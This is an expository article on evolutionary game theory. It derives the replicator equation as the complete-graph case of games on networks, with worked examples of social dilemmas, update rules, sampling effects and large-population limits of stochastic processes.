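# The replicator equation as the complete-graph case of evolutionary games on networks

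## Games, strategy shares and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else is doing. The field began in biology in the 1970s, when John Maynard Smith and George Price took the payoff tables of economic game theory, read the payoffs as reproductive success, and used them to explain why animals of one species so often fight by restrained rules. Each individual in such a model has a strategy, meaning a set way of behaving, and earns payoffs from the individuals it meets, without having to reason about them. Strategies that earn more become more common. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) allow this to happen through genetic inheritance, as when one bacterial strain outgrows another, or through imitation, as when people copy whoever is doing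 well.

The replicator equation, a differential equation, is the best-known model in the field. It assumes a very large, well-mixed population, in which every individual is equally likely to interact with, and to copy or replace, every other. Most real populations are not well mixed. People deal mainly with relatives, colleagues and neighbours, and a cell in a tissue touches only the cells next to it. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, treat both kinds of population in one framework. The replicator equation is the special case of a complete graph, a network in which every node is linked to every other, so it is the natural baseline for studying the effects of other networks.

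### Three social dilemmas

Four payoffs, conventionally written R, S, T and P, completely describe a game in which two players each choose between two strategies, A and B. Each entry below is the payoff to the player named at the left.

| | Other player uses A | Other player uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses A | R | S |
| Player uses B | T | P |

In the games considered here, A is cooperation, B is defection, and two cooperators do better than two defectors (R > P). The difficulty comes from the payoffs when a cooperator meets a defector.

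The donation game is the simplest case. *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) describes a version in which two players decide separately whether to give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5 dollars to themselves. If both give, each gains 10 dollars. If only one gives, the giver loses 5 and the other gains 15. Giving costs 5 dollars whatever the other player does, so each is better off not giving, but if neither gives, both get nothing instead of 10 dollars. In general, a cooperator pays c so that the other player receives b, with b > c, and the payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The donation game is a type of prisoner's dilemma, the class of games in which T > R > P > S.

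In the snowdrift game, a snowdrift has trapped two drivers, and each would like the other to do the shovelling. Sigmund's version again uses money. An experimenter promises each player 40 dollars if together they pay a fee of 30 dollars. If both contribute, they split the fee and each nets 25. If only one contributes, that player nets 10 and the free rider gets 40. If neither contributes, neither gets anything. Each player therefore does best to contribute if the other will not, and to hold back if the other will. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, write the payoffs as R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0, where b is the benefit and c the cost. They note that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when c is between b and 2b, where shovelling alone is worse than staying stuck.

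The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all hold their posts to catch a deer, while any of them could run off after a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives each player a payoff of 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other does. The best reply to a partner who hunts stag is to hunt stag too, so neither player is tempted to exploit the other. But hunting stag is risky, and a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

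| Game | R | S | T | P | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 10 | −5 | 15 | 0 | Always defect |
| Snowdrift game | 25 | 10 | 40 | 0 | Do the opposite of the other |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Do the same as the other |

The ranking of the payoffs R, S, T and P determines which dilemma a game is, whatever their sizes. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) uses the numbers 1 to 4 for its example of a prisoner's dilemma (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2), and assigning the same numbers in a different order gives a stag hunt or a snowdrift game. This prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus 2 in every entry. The added 2 does not change the replicator equation.

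### From growth rates to an equation for shares

A payoff table says nothing yet about change over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied that part with what they called the simplest hypothesis, exponential growth. Let n_A be the number of individuals using strategy A and n_B the number using B, with N = n_A + n_B. Each group grows in proportion to its own size:

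n_A' = r_A n_A and n_B' = r_B n_B,

where the prime means rate of change over time and r_A and r_B are growth rates per head. The whole population then grows at the average rate r̄, weighted by group size. The quantity of interest is the share of A-players, x = n_A/N. Differentiating this quotient gives

x' = n_A'/N − (n_A/N)(N'/N) = r_A x − x r̄ = x(r_A − r̄).

Suppose 40 individuals use A and grow at 5% per unit of time, while 60 use B and grow at 2%. The average growth rate is 3.2%, so the share of A rises at 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.032) = 0.0072, or about 0.7 percentage points per unit of time. The share of B falls even though the group is growing, because it grows more slowly than the average.

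The last step ties growth to the game. Taylor and Jonker take the payoff of a strategy as its growth rate. With π_A for the payoff of A and π̄ for the average payoff in the population, the result is the replicator equation:

x' = x(π_A − π̄).

The equation has the same form for any number of strategies, with one line for each. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) recount in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the same equation had already appeared in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks, and that the name "replicator equation" came a few years after Taylor and Jonker's paper.

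With two strategies the average is π̄ = xπ_A + (1 − x)π_B, so π_A − π̄ = (1 − x)(π_A − π_B), and the equation becomes

x' = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the population is split evenly and is zero when everyone plays the same strategy. It is never negative, so it affects only how fast x changes, while the payoff difference determines the direction.

The payoffs themselves depend on x. In a well-mixed population a player meets an A-player with probability x and a B-player with probability 1 − x, hence

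π_A = Rx + S(1 − x) and π_B = Tx + P(1 − x),

and the difference between them is

π_A − π_B = (R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x).

Adding the same amount to R and T, or to S and P, does not change this difference, which is why the extra 2 in the example above drops out. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the speed of the process.

Taylor and Jonker treat exponential growth as an assumption, and they remark that other assumptions about how payoff translates into growth could lead to different conclusions about stability. They give the example of discrete generations, where the population moves in jumps and can overshoot a mixture that would be stable in continuous time. The equation also treats x as a smooth quantity, which strictly requires an infinite population or reading x as an expected value. It includes no mutation, so a strategy that is absent stays absent.

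### Four possible flows

A rest point is a share x at which x' = 0. The two ends, x = 0 and x = 1, are always rest points, because a population in which everyone uses the same strategy has nothing else to copy or inherit. Any further rest point requires equal payoffs, π_A = π_B, and solving for x gives

x* = (S − P)/(S − P + T − R).

The payoff difference is linear in x, so it crosses zero at most once, and its signs at the two ends determine the qualitative dynamics. Near x = 0, an A-player meets almost only B-players, so the difference is close to S − P. Near x = 1, it is close to R − T. Four combinations of signs are possible.

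| S − P (A is rare) | R − T (A is common) | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | A takes over from any mixed start | Donation game with defection as A |
| negative | negative | B takes over from any mixed start | Donation game with cooperation as A |
| positive | negative | A and B coexist at x* | Snowdrift game |
| negative | positive | The start decides; x* is the threshold | Stag hunt |

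If both differences are zero, every share is a rest point. Traulsen and Hauert note that this neutral case is of little interest in the replicator equation but becomes the standard of comparison in finite populations.

In the donation game with Sigmund's numbers, the payoff difference is −5 at every value of x (in general it is −c), so x' = −5x(1 − x) and cooperation declines from any mixed starting point. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially at rate 5. If one dollar of payoff adds one unit to the growth rate, a population that is 99% cooperators is down to 1% after about 1.8 units of time. The average payoff is 10x, so selection lowers it from 9.90 dollars to 0.10 dollars over that time.

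The snowdrift game has a rest point in the middle. A contributor earns 25x + 10(1 − x) on average and a free rider earns 40x. Subtracting,

π_A − π_B = 10(1 − x) − 15x = 10 − 25x,

which is zero at x* = 0.4. At that point a contributor gets 25 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6 = 16 dollars and a free rider gets 40 × 0.4 = 16, so neither type has an advantage. If only 20% contribute, contributors average 13 dollars against 8 for free riders, and their share grows. If 60% contribute, they average 19 against 24, and their share shrinks. The population therefore moves toward 40% contributors from either side. The general formula in Doebeli and Hauert, x* = 1 − c/(2b − c), gives the same answer for b = 40 and c = 30. It is still a dilemma: the population settles at an average of 16 dollars a head, when universal contribution would bring 25.

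With Skyrms's stag hunt the payoff difference is x − 3(1 − x) = 4x − 3, so the rest point is x* = 3/4, and this time it is unstable. Stag hunters earn more when their share is above 3/4, and it then grows to 1, but below 3/4 they die out. A larger range of starting points leads to all hare hunting, so game theorists call hare hunting risk dominant. Skyrms asks how a population of hare hunters could ever come to hunt stag under the replicator equation. It cannot, because hunting hare always has the higher payoff near the all-hare state, so the equation does not explain how cooperation could start.

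The Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, connects the replicator equation to classical game theory. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that every stable rest point of the equation is a Nash equilibrium, but an unstable one need not be. For example, universal cooperation in the donation game is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium, because a single defector would do better than the cooperators and start the collapse of cooperation.

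### What a third strategy adds

With two strategies a population can only move along a line, so it ends at a rest point. With three it can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, and in a symmetric version of the game the only rest point with all three present is an even split. Sigmund shows that if a win adds exactly as much to payoff as a loss subtracts, the product of the three shares never changes, so the population cycles around the even split on a closed orbit. If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the population spirals inward to equal shares. If a loss subtracts more, it spirals outward, spending longer and longer close to one pure state before swinging abruptly to the next. Biologists have found such cycles. Males of the lizard *Uta stansburiana* guard one female closely, guard several loosely, or sneak matings with unguarded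 ones, and all three types persist. *E. coli* has a similar cycle among an ordinary strain, one that produces a toxin and is immune to it, and one that is only immune, but there a single strain survives. Four strategies also allow chaotic motion, and Hofbauer and Sigmund judged a complete classification out of reach. Parts of the problem have since been solved. *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (2026) covers the "conservative" games, which are related to the evenly balanced rock-paper-scissors, and sorts those with coexistence into exactly five classes. Two strategies are enough for most questions about networks, though.

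### Graphs, selection strength and update rules

A graph, in this field also called a network, is a set of nodes and a set of links between pairs of them. Each node holds one player. A player's neighbours are the players it is linked to, and the number of neighbours is the node's degree, k. In a regular graph all nodes have the same degree. A ring in which everyone has a neighbour on each side is regular with k = 2, and a square grid whose edges wrap around is regular with k = 4. The complete graph is also regular, with k = N − 1.

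Links usually determine both who plays the game with whom and who can copy or replace whom. The two relations could have different graphs, as *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* points out, but most models use one for both. A player's payoff is either the sum over games with all its neighbours, as in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006), or the average, as in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). On a regular graph, where every player has k neighbours, the choice is harmless because the sum is k times the average. Where degrees differ, well-connected players collect larger sums simply by playing more games.

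A game's payoff may determine only part of a player's fitness. Ohtsuki and Nowak define fitness as 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff and w, between 0 and 1, is the selection strength. At w = 0 all players have fitness 1, so the game has no effect and any change is random. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff. Weak selection is the limit in which w is close to 0, usually justified on the grounds that any one game contributes only a little to an individual's success. Other papers write fitness as 1 + δπ, which is equivalent, with δ = w/(1 − w), when players compete in proportion to fitness, because only fitness ratios then matter. The traditional replicator equation omits w because, with fitness as the growth rate, the two strategies' growth rates differ by w(π_A − π_B), so w changes the speed of the dynamics but not their direction or rest points.

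The model also needs an update rule, which specifies who changes strategy, whom they copy, and with what probability. Ohtsuki and Nowak consider four. Under birth-death updating, one player from the whole population reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. Under imitation, a random player either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to its own fitness and that of each neighbour. Under pairwise comparison, a random player looks at one random neighbour and adopts that neighbour's strategy with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff advantage, usually given by the Fermi rule.

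The rules have biological names but do not require anyone to die. Death-birth updating also describes a person who drops an old habit and picks up a new one from a friend, with successful friends more likely to be copied. Terminology also varies between papers. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) uses "Death-Birth rule" for a rule under which a player may also keep her own strategy, which is much closer to imitation in the sense above. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* distinguishes further variants in which payoff affects who dies instead of who reproduces.

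A small example shows how much the rules can differ in the same situation. The graph is regular with k = 3, and the players play Sigmund's donation game with summed payoffs and w = 0.01. A defector has one cooperating neighbour and two defecting ones, so it earns 15 from the cooperator and 0 from the others. The cooperating neighbour's other two neighbours also cooperate, so it earns 10 + 10 − 5 = 15. The two defecting neighbours meet only defectors and earn 0. The middle defector and its cooperating neighbour therefore each have fitness 1.14, and each defecting neighbour has fitness 0.99.

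Suppose the middle player is now the one to update. Under death-birth updating the cooperator's strategy takes the place with probability 1.14/(1.14 + 0.99 + 0.99), about 36.5%, compared with 33.3% if the game had no effect. Under imitation the middle player's own fitness joins the sum, and the probability is 1.14/4.26, about 26.8%, compared with 25%. Under pairwise comparison the player looks at the cooperator one time in three, finds no difference in payoff, and switches half the time. That makes 16.7%, exactly the figure for random change. (Birth-death updating has no counterpart to this calculation, since the first step there depends on the fitness of the entire population.)

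The cooperator has an advantage under the first two rules but not under pairwise comparison, although the payoffs are the same under each rule. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to the information each rule uses. Under death-birth updating, a player ignores its own payoff and compares the payoffs of all its neighbours, whereas under pairwise comparison it compares its own payoff with that of a single neighbour. According to *Evolutionary game theory*, the choice of rule generally does not change the evolutionary outcome in a well-mixed population.

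## What it means for a population to be well mixed

Models that researchers call well mixed give all players equal chances of interacting, but they differ in how many games each player plays and whether players copy the same people they play with. In some, everyone plays everyone. In others, each player meets one or a few others at random, or the population repeatedly splits into small random groups.

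*Local Replicator Dynamics* (Hilbe, 2011) treats equal chances of meeting as one of four premises behind the replicator equation. The others are that players face a representative sample of the population before anyone copies another's strategy, that the set of strategies is finite, and that the population is infinite. Equal chances of meeting do not guarantee a representative sample, since a player may meet only one randomly chosen opponent.

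A complete graph provides the sample directly, because each player plays all N − 1 others. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* adds that the graph is well mixed only if all its links have the same weight, where a link's weight is how much playing or copying happens along it. A village in which everyone knows everyone is not well mixed if people deal mostly with their own families.

### Why the number of cooperators is enough

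A full description of a population on a network lists every player's strategy. With two strategies and N players there are 2^N possible lists, which for 100 players is more than 10^30. On a complete graph, the number of cooperators is enough to describe the population, because every player is a neighbour of every other and swapping two players does not affect payoffs or copying. A population of 100 players therefore has only 101 distinct states.

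The replicator equation depends on the population being well mixed. For a two-strategy game, its only variable is x, the share of cooperators, and x can determine its own rate of change only if it also determines the payoffs and the chances of copying.

An example with four players shows how the property fails on other graphs. Two of the players cooperate in the donation game, and each player adds up the payoffs from all its games. On the complete graph, each cooperator plays three games, loses 3c and gains b from the other cooperator, while each defector gains 2b. On a ring, each player has two neighbours, and the payoffs depend on where the cooperators are.

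| Graph and arrangement | Each cooperator | Each defector | With b = 15, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, any arrangement | b − 3c | 2b | 0 and 30 |
| Ring, cooperators side by side | b − 2c | b | 5 and 15 |
| Ring, cooperators and defectors alternating | −2c | 2b | −10 and 30 |

There are six ways to choose two cooperators out of four players. On the ring, four of them put the cooperators side by side and two put them opposite each other. The share of cooperators, x, is 50% in every case, but the defectors' lead is 10 dollars when the cooperators are side by side and 40 dollars when they are opposite, so no equation in x alone can be exact for the ring.

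Even on a highly symmetric network, the arrangement of mutants can affect the outcome as well as their number. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Structural symmetry in evolutionary games*, prove that any two states with the same number of mutants, if there are more than one, are guaranteed to be equivalent only in a well-mixed population. Their example is a snowdrift game with death-birth updating, played by six players with three neighbours each on a graph that looks the same from every node and along every link. Two cooperators take over the whole population with probability 0.3126 if they are neighbours and 0.2607 if they are not.

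The players must also be interchangeable. McAvoy and Hauert consider a donation game on a complete graph of three players, where cooperation gives a benefit of 4 and costs 1 for one player and 3 for each of the other two. A single cooperator takes over with probability 0.2232 if it is the low-cost player and 0.1842 if it is one of the others. The number of cooperators therefore doesn't fully describe the population's state, even though the graph is complete. The replicator equation assumes that everyone plays the same game with the same payoffs, as well as that everyone is connected.

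### Who plays with whom and who copies whom

People often learn from individuals they never play with, and a single graph for both playing and copying cannot represent this. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, point out that people seldom deal regularly with their role models, and that a circle of close friends may overlap little with a professional network. They therefore use two graphs on the same set of players, an interaction graph for the games and a replacement graph for the copying.

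The number of cooperators describes the whole state only if the graph for playing and the graph for copying are both complete. In the four-player example, suppose everyone plays everyone, but each player copies only its two neighbours on the ring. A cooperator then earns 0 and a defector 30 in every arrangement. If the cooperators sit side by side, a player who looks at a random neighbour sees the other strategy half the time. If cooperators and defectors alternate, the player sees the other strategy every time, so opportunities to switch come twice as often. If players instead play on the ring and copy on the complete graph, those opportunities are equally frequent in both arrangements, but the payoff gap is 10 when the cooperators sit side by side and 40 when they alternate with defectors.

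In large populations the requirement is looser. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, in *Evolutionary graph theory* (2007), study populations under weak selection in which players play along the links of one random regular graph and copy along the links of another, the replacement graph. They recover the well-mixed equation in the limit where one graph has far more links per player than the other, or where the two share hardly any links. Copying makes neighbours on the replacement graph alike, but this changes payoffs only if players also play along the links through which they copy.

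### Random strangers and small groups

A player need not meet everyone for the replicator equation to hold. Suppose each player in an infinite population plays k random strangers. On average kx of them are cooperators, so the average payoff per game is the same for any k. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, note that a small k only makes payoffs vary more among players with the same strategy. In an infinite population this variation averages out if the probability of copying is a linear function of the payoff difference. Even a single encounter can be enough: *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) derives the equation for players who compare the payoffs of the moment instead of averages. (Under the Fermi rule, which is not linear, single-game payoffs do change the dynamics.)

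This argument assumes that a player does not compare itself with someone it has just played. If it does, the comparison is no longer between two independent samples. Take a cooperator and a defector who play each other once and k − 1 random strangers each. In their shared game the cooperator gets −c and the defector b, a difference of −c − b. In the other games the cooperator is behind by c on average. The average difference per game is

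[(−c − b) + (k − 1)(−c)]/k = −c − b/k,

and the equation becomes x' = x(1 − x)(−c − b/k). The additional term arises because the cooperator has paid to help the very player it is competing with. In the donation game this only speeds up the decline of cooperation, but in other games it can change the outcome. Hauert and Miękisz derive the general formulas, and applying them to the snowdrift game and stag hunt described earlier gives the following.

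| Game | Competitors do not play each other (any k) | They do, k = 10 | They do, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game: payoff difference | −5 | −6.5 | −8.75 |
| Snowdrift game: stable share of contributors | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: share needed for stag to spread | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 |

When each player plays four games, cooperators die out in the snowdrift game, and they also die out in the stag hunt from any starting mix of strategies. If each player plays only one game, only the payoffs S and T matter, and defection wins in all three games.

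On a complete graph, competitors always play each other, but that is only one of the N − 1 games each of them plays. The four-player example fits the same formula, since the defectors led by 30 dollars over three games, or 10 per game, which is c + b/3. As N grows, the additional term b/(N − 1) goes to zero, and the complete graph gives the ordinary replicator equation.

The choice between these two baselines can determine whether a network seems to help cooperation. Hauert and Miękisz simulated the snowdrift game on a square grid with four neighbours per player. When the cost of cooperation was high, the grid had fewer cooperators than the ordinary replicator equation predicts, but more than predicted by the version in which competitors play each other.

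Hilbe reaches a similar equation from small groups. An infinite population splits at random into groups of N, and all members of a group play one another. One member then compares its average payoff with that of a random member of the group and copies with a probability linear in the difference. After that the groups dissolve and new ones form. Averaging over all possible groups gives a replicator equation with altered payoffs, in which each entry of the payoff table loses 1/N of the two players' combined payoff. R becomes R − 2R/N, for example, and S becomes S − (S + T)/N. For the donation game the result is

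x' = −x(1 − x)[(N − 1)c + b]/N.

This is the equation for k = N − 1 partners, multiplied by (N − 1)/N. The factor appears because Hilbe lets players pick themselves as the role model, which slows the process without changing its direction.

In small groups a strategy can spread by lowering others' payoffs as well as by raising its own. In one of Hilbe's examples, R = 10, S = 1, T = 9 and P = 0, so cooperating earns one more than defecting whatever the other player does. The ordinary replicator equation therefore predicts universal cooperation. But in every mixed group of four, defectors average 2 more than cooperators: 9 against 7 with one defector, 6 against 4 with two, and 3 against 1 with three. Members of all-cooperator groups do best, with 10 each, but these groups contain no defector who could copy them. The altered payoffs for groups of four are R = 5, S = −1.5, T = 6.5 and P = 0,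 which is a prisoner's dilemma, and defection takes over whenever groups have fewer than ten members.

Hilbe doubts that people would behave this way in a laboratory, since they look ahead as well as imitate. Still, he considers copying within the group more plausible than copying from the whole population, because people can judge how their everyday partners are doing but may never meet a random role model. The groups in his model are random, so every pair of players is equally likely to share one. The model differs from the replicator equation in that players compete with the few people they have just played.

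### Can fast rewiring replace a complete graph?

A sparse network behaves much like a complete graph if its links change quickly and without regard to strategy, since each player soon meets many others. Hauert and Miękisz analyse an extreme case, a random-matching model that places all players afresh on a random regular graph before every update, so clusters of cooperators cannot form. In an infinite population, the rest points are the ordinary ones if players copy someone from the whole population. If they copy a current neighbour, the rest points shift as in the table above, but only slightly when each player has many neighbours.

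In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* (2006), Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak let links form and break at rates that depend on the two players' strategies. When linking is much faster than copying, each pair of strategies has a fixed fraction φ of its possible links active at any time. Average payoffs are then the same as on a complete graph where each entry of the payoff table is multiplied by the φ for that pair. This changes only the speed of evolution if φ is the same for every pair, but can change the game itself if φ differs between pairs.

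In one example, b = 1 and c = 0.5, and links between cooperators last longest. The chosen rates keep about 62% of cooperator–cooperator links active, 17% of mixed links and 33% of defector–defector links. Multiplying the payoffs by these fractions gives R = 0.31, S = −0.08, T = 0.17 and P = 0. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game like the stag hunt, in which cooperation spreads if a little over a third of the population cooperates at the start. In simulations with 100 players, the results matched the prediction for either very fast or very slow linking, except over about a tenfold range in the ratio of the speed of linking to the speed of strategy change.

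The number of cooperators still describes the whole state here, so that property alone does not guarantee the original replicator equation. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) gives another example, in which strategies range continuously from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). Links have strengths that represent how often two players meet, and each strength moves quickly toward the average of the two players' strategies. Players with the same strategy therefore have the same link strengths and are interchangeable, as on a complete graph, so the distribution of strategies fully describes a large population.

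The payoffs, however, are not those of a complete graph. Consider a population with a share w of full cooperators, the rest being full defectors. Two cooperators have a link of strength 1, a cooperator and a defector one of strength 1/2, and two defectors one of strength 0. Relative to population size, a cooperator receives bw and pays c[w + (1 − w)/2], while a defector receives bw/2. The cooperator's advantage is

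½[(b − c)w − c],

which is positive when w is above c/(b − c). With b = 15 and c = 5, cooperators earn more once they are a majority. On a large complete graph with equal link strengths they are behind by c at every w, because everyone receives the same benefits and b cancels out.

Russell and colleagues compared the two networks under a Fermi rule that moves players gradually toward the strategies of others. Without noise, all players within each network converge on one level of cooperation, and in the simulations this level was at least as high on the fast network as on the complete graph. The difference was negligible when b was well below 3c and large when b was well above it. When they added small random changes of strategy to a simulation with 11 players, b = 4 and c = 1, players drifted toward defection on the complete graph and toward cooperation on the fast network. These results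 depend on a linking rule that favours cooperators. If all links had the same strength regardless of strategy, the model would reduce to the complete graph.

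## From a complete graph to a differential equation

On a complete graph with equal links, the number of A-players describes the whole population, and each update changes that number by at most one. In a population of N players, the number therefore follows a random walk between 0 and N. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2005) derives a differential equation from this walk by letting N go to infinity. Two common update rules have different limits, only one of which is the replicator equation.

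### The chance of a step up or down

Suppose that i of the N players use A. Everyone plays everyone else once and takes the average payoff, and players do not play against themselves. An A-player then meets i − 1 other A-players and N − i B-players, while a B-player meets i A-players and N − i − 1 other B-players. Their payoffs are

π_A = [R(i − 1) + S(N − i)]/(N − 1) and π_B = [Ti + P(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1).

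The update rule is a form of pairwise comparison, in which the updating player (the focal player) adopts the strategy of the player it looks at (the role model) with probability

p = 1/2 + (w/2)(π_model − π_focal)/Δ.

Here w is the selection strength, between 0 and 1, and Δ is the largest payoff difference the game allows, which keeps p between 0 and 1. If the two players earn the same payoff, the focal player switches half the time.

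The number of A-players rises by one when the focal player uses B, the role model uses A and the focal player copies. The probability of this, T+, is the product of the three chances. T−, the probability that the number falls by one, follows in the same way. (Neither has anything to do with the payoff T.)

T+ = [1/2 + (w/2)(π_A − π_B)/Δ] × (i/N) × (N − i)/N

T− = [1/2 − (w/2)(π_A − π_B)/Δ] × (i/N) × (N − i)/N

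Otherwise nothing changes. Both probabilities are zero at i = 0 and i = N. Strictly, the role model is one of the N − 1 other players, so one N should be N − 1, but the difference vanishes as N grows.

Traulsen and colleagues use a donation game with b = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.9, and add 0.5 to every payoff so that none is negative. A defector gets 0.5 from another defector and 1.5 from a cooperator. A cooperator gets 0 from a defector and 1 from another cooperator. The largest possible payoff difference is therefore Δ = 1.5. Traulsen and colleagues track the share of defectors, x = i/N, so A is defection here.

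With 20 defectors among 200 players, the average payoff is about 1.40 for defectors and 0.90 for cooperators. The difference is 0.505, which equals c + b/(N − 1), as in the earlier calculation for players who compete with their own partners. A cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.65, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.35. Each kind of encounter happens in 9% of updates (0.1 × 0.9), so the number of defectors rises by one in 5.9% of updates (T+) and falls by one in 3.1% (T−). It stays the same in the other 91%.

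### Drift and noise

Time runs in generations of N updates, so that each player updates once per generation on average. One update moves x by 1/N, and there are N of them in a generation, so the two factors cancel. The expected change in x per generation is

T+ − T− = (w/Δ) x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

The terms with 1/2 cancel because copying that doesn't depend on payoffs goes in both directions equally often. In the example this drift is 0.027, so the defectors' expected share rises by 2.7 percentage points in the next generation.

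Chance adds a deviation in either direction. The variance of a single update is close to (T+ + T−)/N², so the N nearly independent updates in a generation have a total variance of about (T+ + T−)/N. For 200 players, the standard deviation is √(0.09/200), or 2.1 percentage points, almost as large as the drift. For 20,000 players it is 0.21 points, while the drift is still 2.7 points. Because the noise shrinks as 1/√N and the drift stays the same, the dynamics approach a differential equation as N grows.

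Traulsen and colleagues obtain the same result more formally. They begin with the master equation, which gives the probability of each value of i after an update from the probabilities before it. They then treat x as a continuous quantity, expand everything in powers of 1/N and drop the higher terms. This produces a Fokker–Planck equation, an equation for how a probability distribution moves and spreads. An equivalent description for a single population is

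x' = (T+ − T−) + √[(T+ + T−)/N] ξ,

where ξ stands for random jolts that are independent from one moment to the next. The noise is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so it cannot bring back a lost strategy.

Under this copying rule, T+ + T− equals x(1 − x) whatever the payoffs are, so the noise is the same in every game. In *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2012) find the same for any number of strategies, if the chance that one player copies another and the chance that the second copies the first add up to a constant. In their test case, a rock-paper-scissors game with 1,000 players, the paths from the noisy equation look just like those from simulations of individual players.

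### Letting N go to infinity

For finite N the payoff gap contains a correction for the missing games against oneself:

π_A − π_B = {N[(R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x)] − (R − P)}/(N − 1).

As N grows the R − P term becomes negligible, N/(N − 1) goes to 1, and the gap becomes (R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x), the payoff difference in an infinite well-mixed population. The noise disappears at the same time. What remains is

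x' = κx(1 − x)(π_A − π_B) = κx(π_A − π̄), with κ = w/Δ.

This is the replicator equation multiplied by a constant, which only sets the unit of time.

In the donation game κ is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and the payoff gap is 0.5, so x' = 0.3x(1 − x). The ratio of defectors to cooperators grows exponentially at rate 0.3. As defectors go from 10% to 50% of the population, this ratio rises from 1/9 to 1, which takes (ln 9)/0.3, or about 7.3 generations.

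### The Moran process and the adjusted equation

The Moran process, a standard model in genetics, takes its name from the statistician P. A. P. Moran. It is birth-death updating on a complete graph, with reproduction in proportion to fitness, except that the offspring may also land on its own parent, in which case nothing changes. With fitness f = 1 − w + wπ and average fitness f̄, the probabilities are

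T+ = (f_A/f̄) x(1 − x) and T− = (f_B/f̄) x(1 − x).

Since f_A − f_B = w(π_A − π_B), subtracting and letting N go to infinity gives

x' = x(1 − x) w(π_A − π_B)/(1 − w + wπ̄).

This is the adjusted replicator equation, which Maynard Smith introduced in 1982. It divides the effect of selection by the population's average fitness. As long as average fitness is positive, the division doesn't change the direction of evolution or the rest points, but it does change the speed, by an amount that varies as the population evolves.

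In the donation game the average payoff is 1 − 0.5x, so average fitness falls from 1 to 0.55 as defection spreads. The fitness gap between defectors and cooperators stays at 0.45, which is 45% of the average when defectors are rare and 82% when they have nearly taken over. Integrating the equation gives 4.3 generations for defectors to grow from 10% to 50% of the population.

| Donation game, b = 1, c = 0.5, w = 0.9 | Copying linear in the payoff difference | Moran process |
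|---|---|---|
| T+ with 20 defectors among 200 players | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| T− with 20 defectors among 200 players | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Drift per generation | 2.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Noise per generation | 2.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Limiting equation | Replicator equation | Adjusted replicator equation |
| Time from 10% to 50% defectors in the limit | 7.3 generations | 4.3 generations |

Which process is faster depends on how time is scaled and on the baseline payoff. Without selection, the copying rule changes the population's composition half as often as the Moran process, because the focal player keeps its strategy half the time. To make the two comparable, Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, puts an extra factor of 1/2 into the Moran process. With that factor, the Moran process would take 8.6 generations, longer than the copying rule's 7.3. Adding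 another 5 to every payoff leaves the copying rule at 7.3 generations but slows the original Moran process to about 26, because the same payoff difference is then a smaller fraction of average fitness.

Traulsen and colleagues checked both limits by simulation, starting from 10% defectors and averaging over a million runs. With 200 players, the Moran process approached universal defection much faster than the copying rule, as the two equations predict. They then varied N and measured the share of defectors at the time when each equation predicts 50%. The gap between the average share and 50% shrank in proportion to 1/N, and so did the variance between runs.

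Because the variance is proportional to 1/N, a single run typically deviates from the equation by an amount proportional to 1/√N, much more than the average over many runs does. Under the copying rule, a small-noise estimate from the formulas above gives a typical deviation at that moment of about 12 percentage points for 200 players and 1.2 points for 20,000. The equation describes the average of many small populations well, but any one of them may be far from it.

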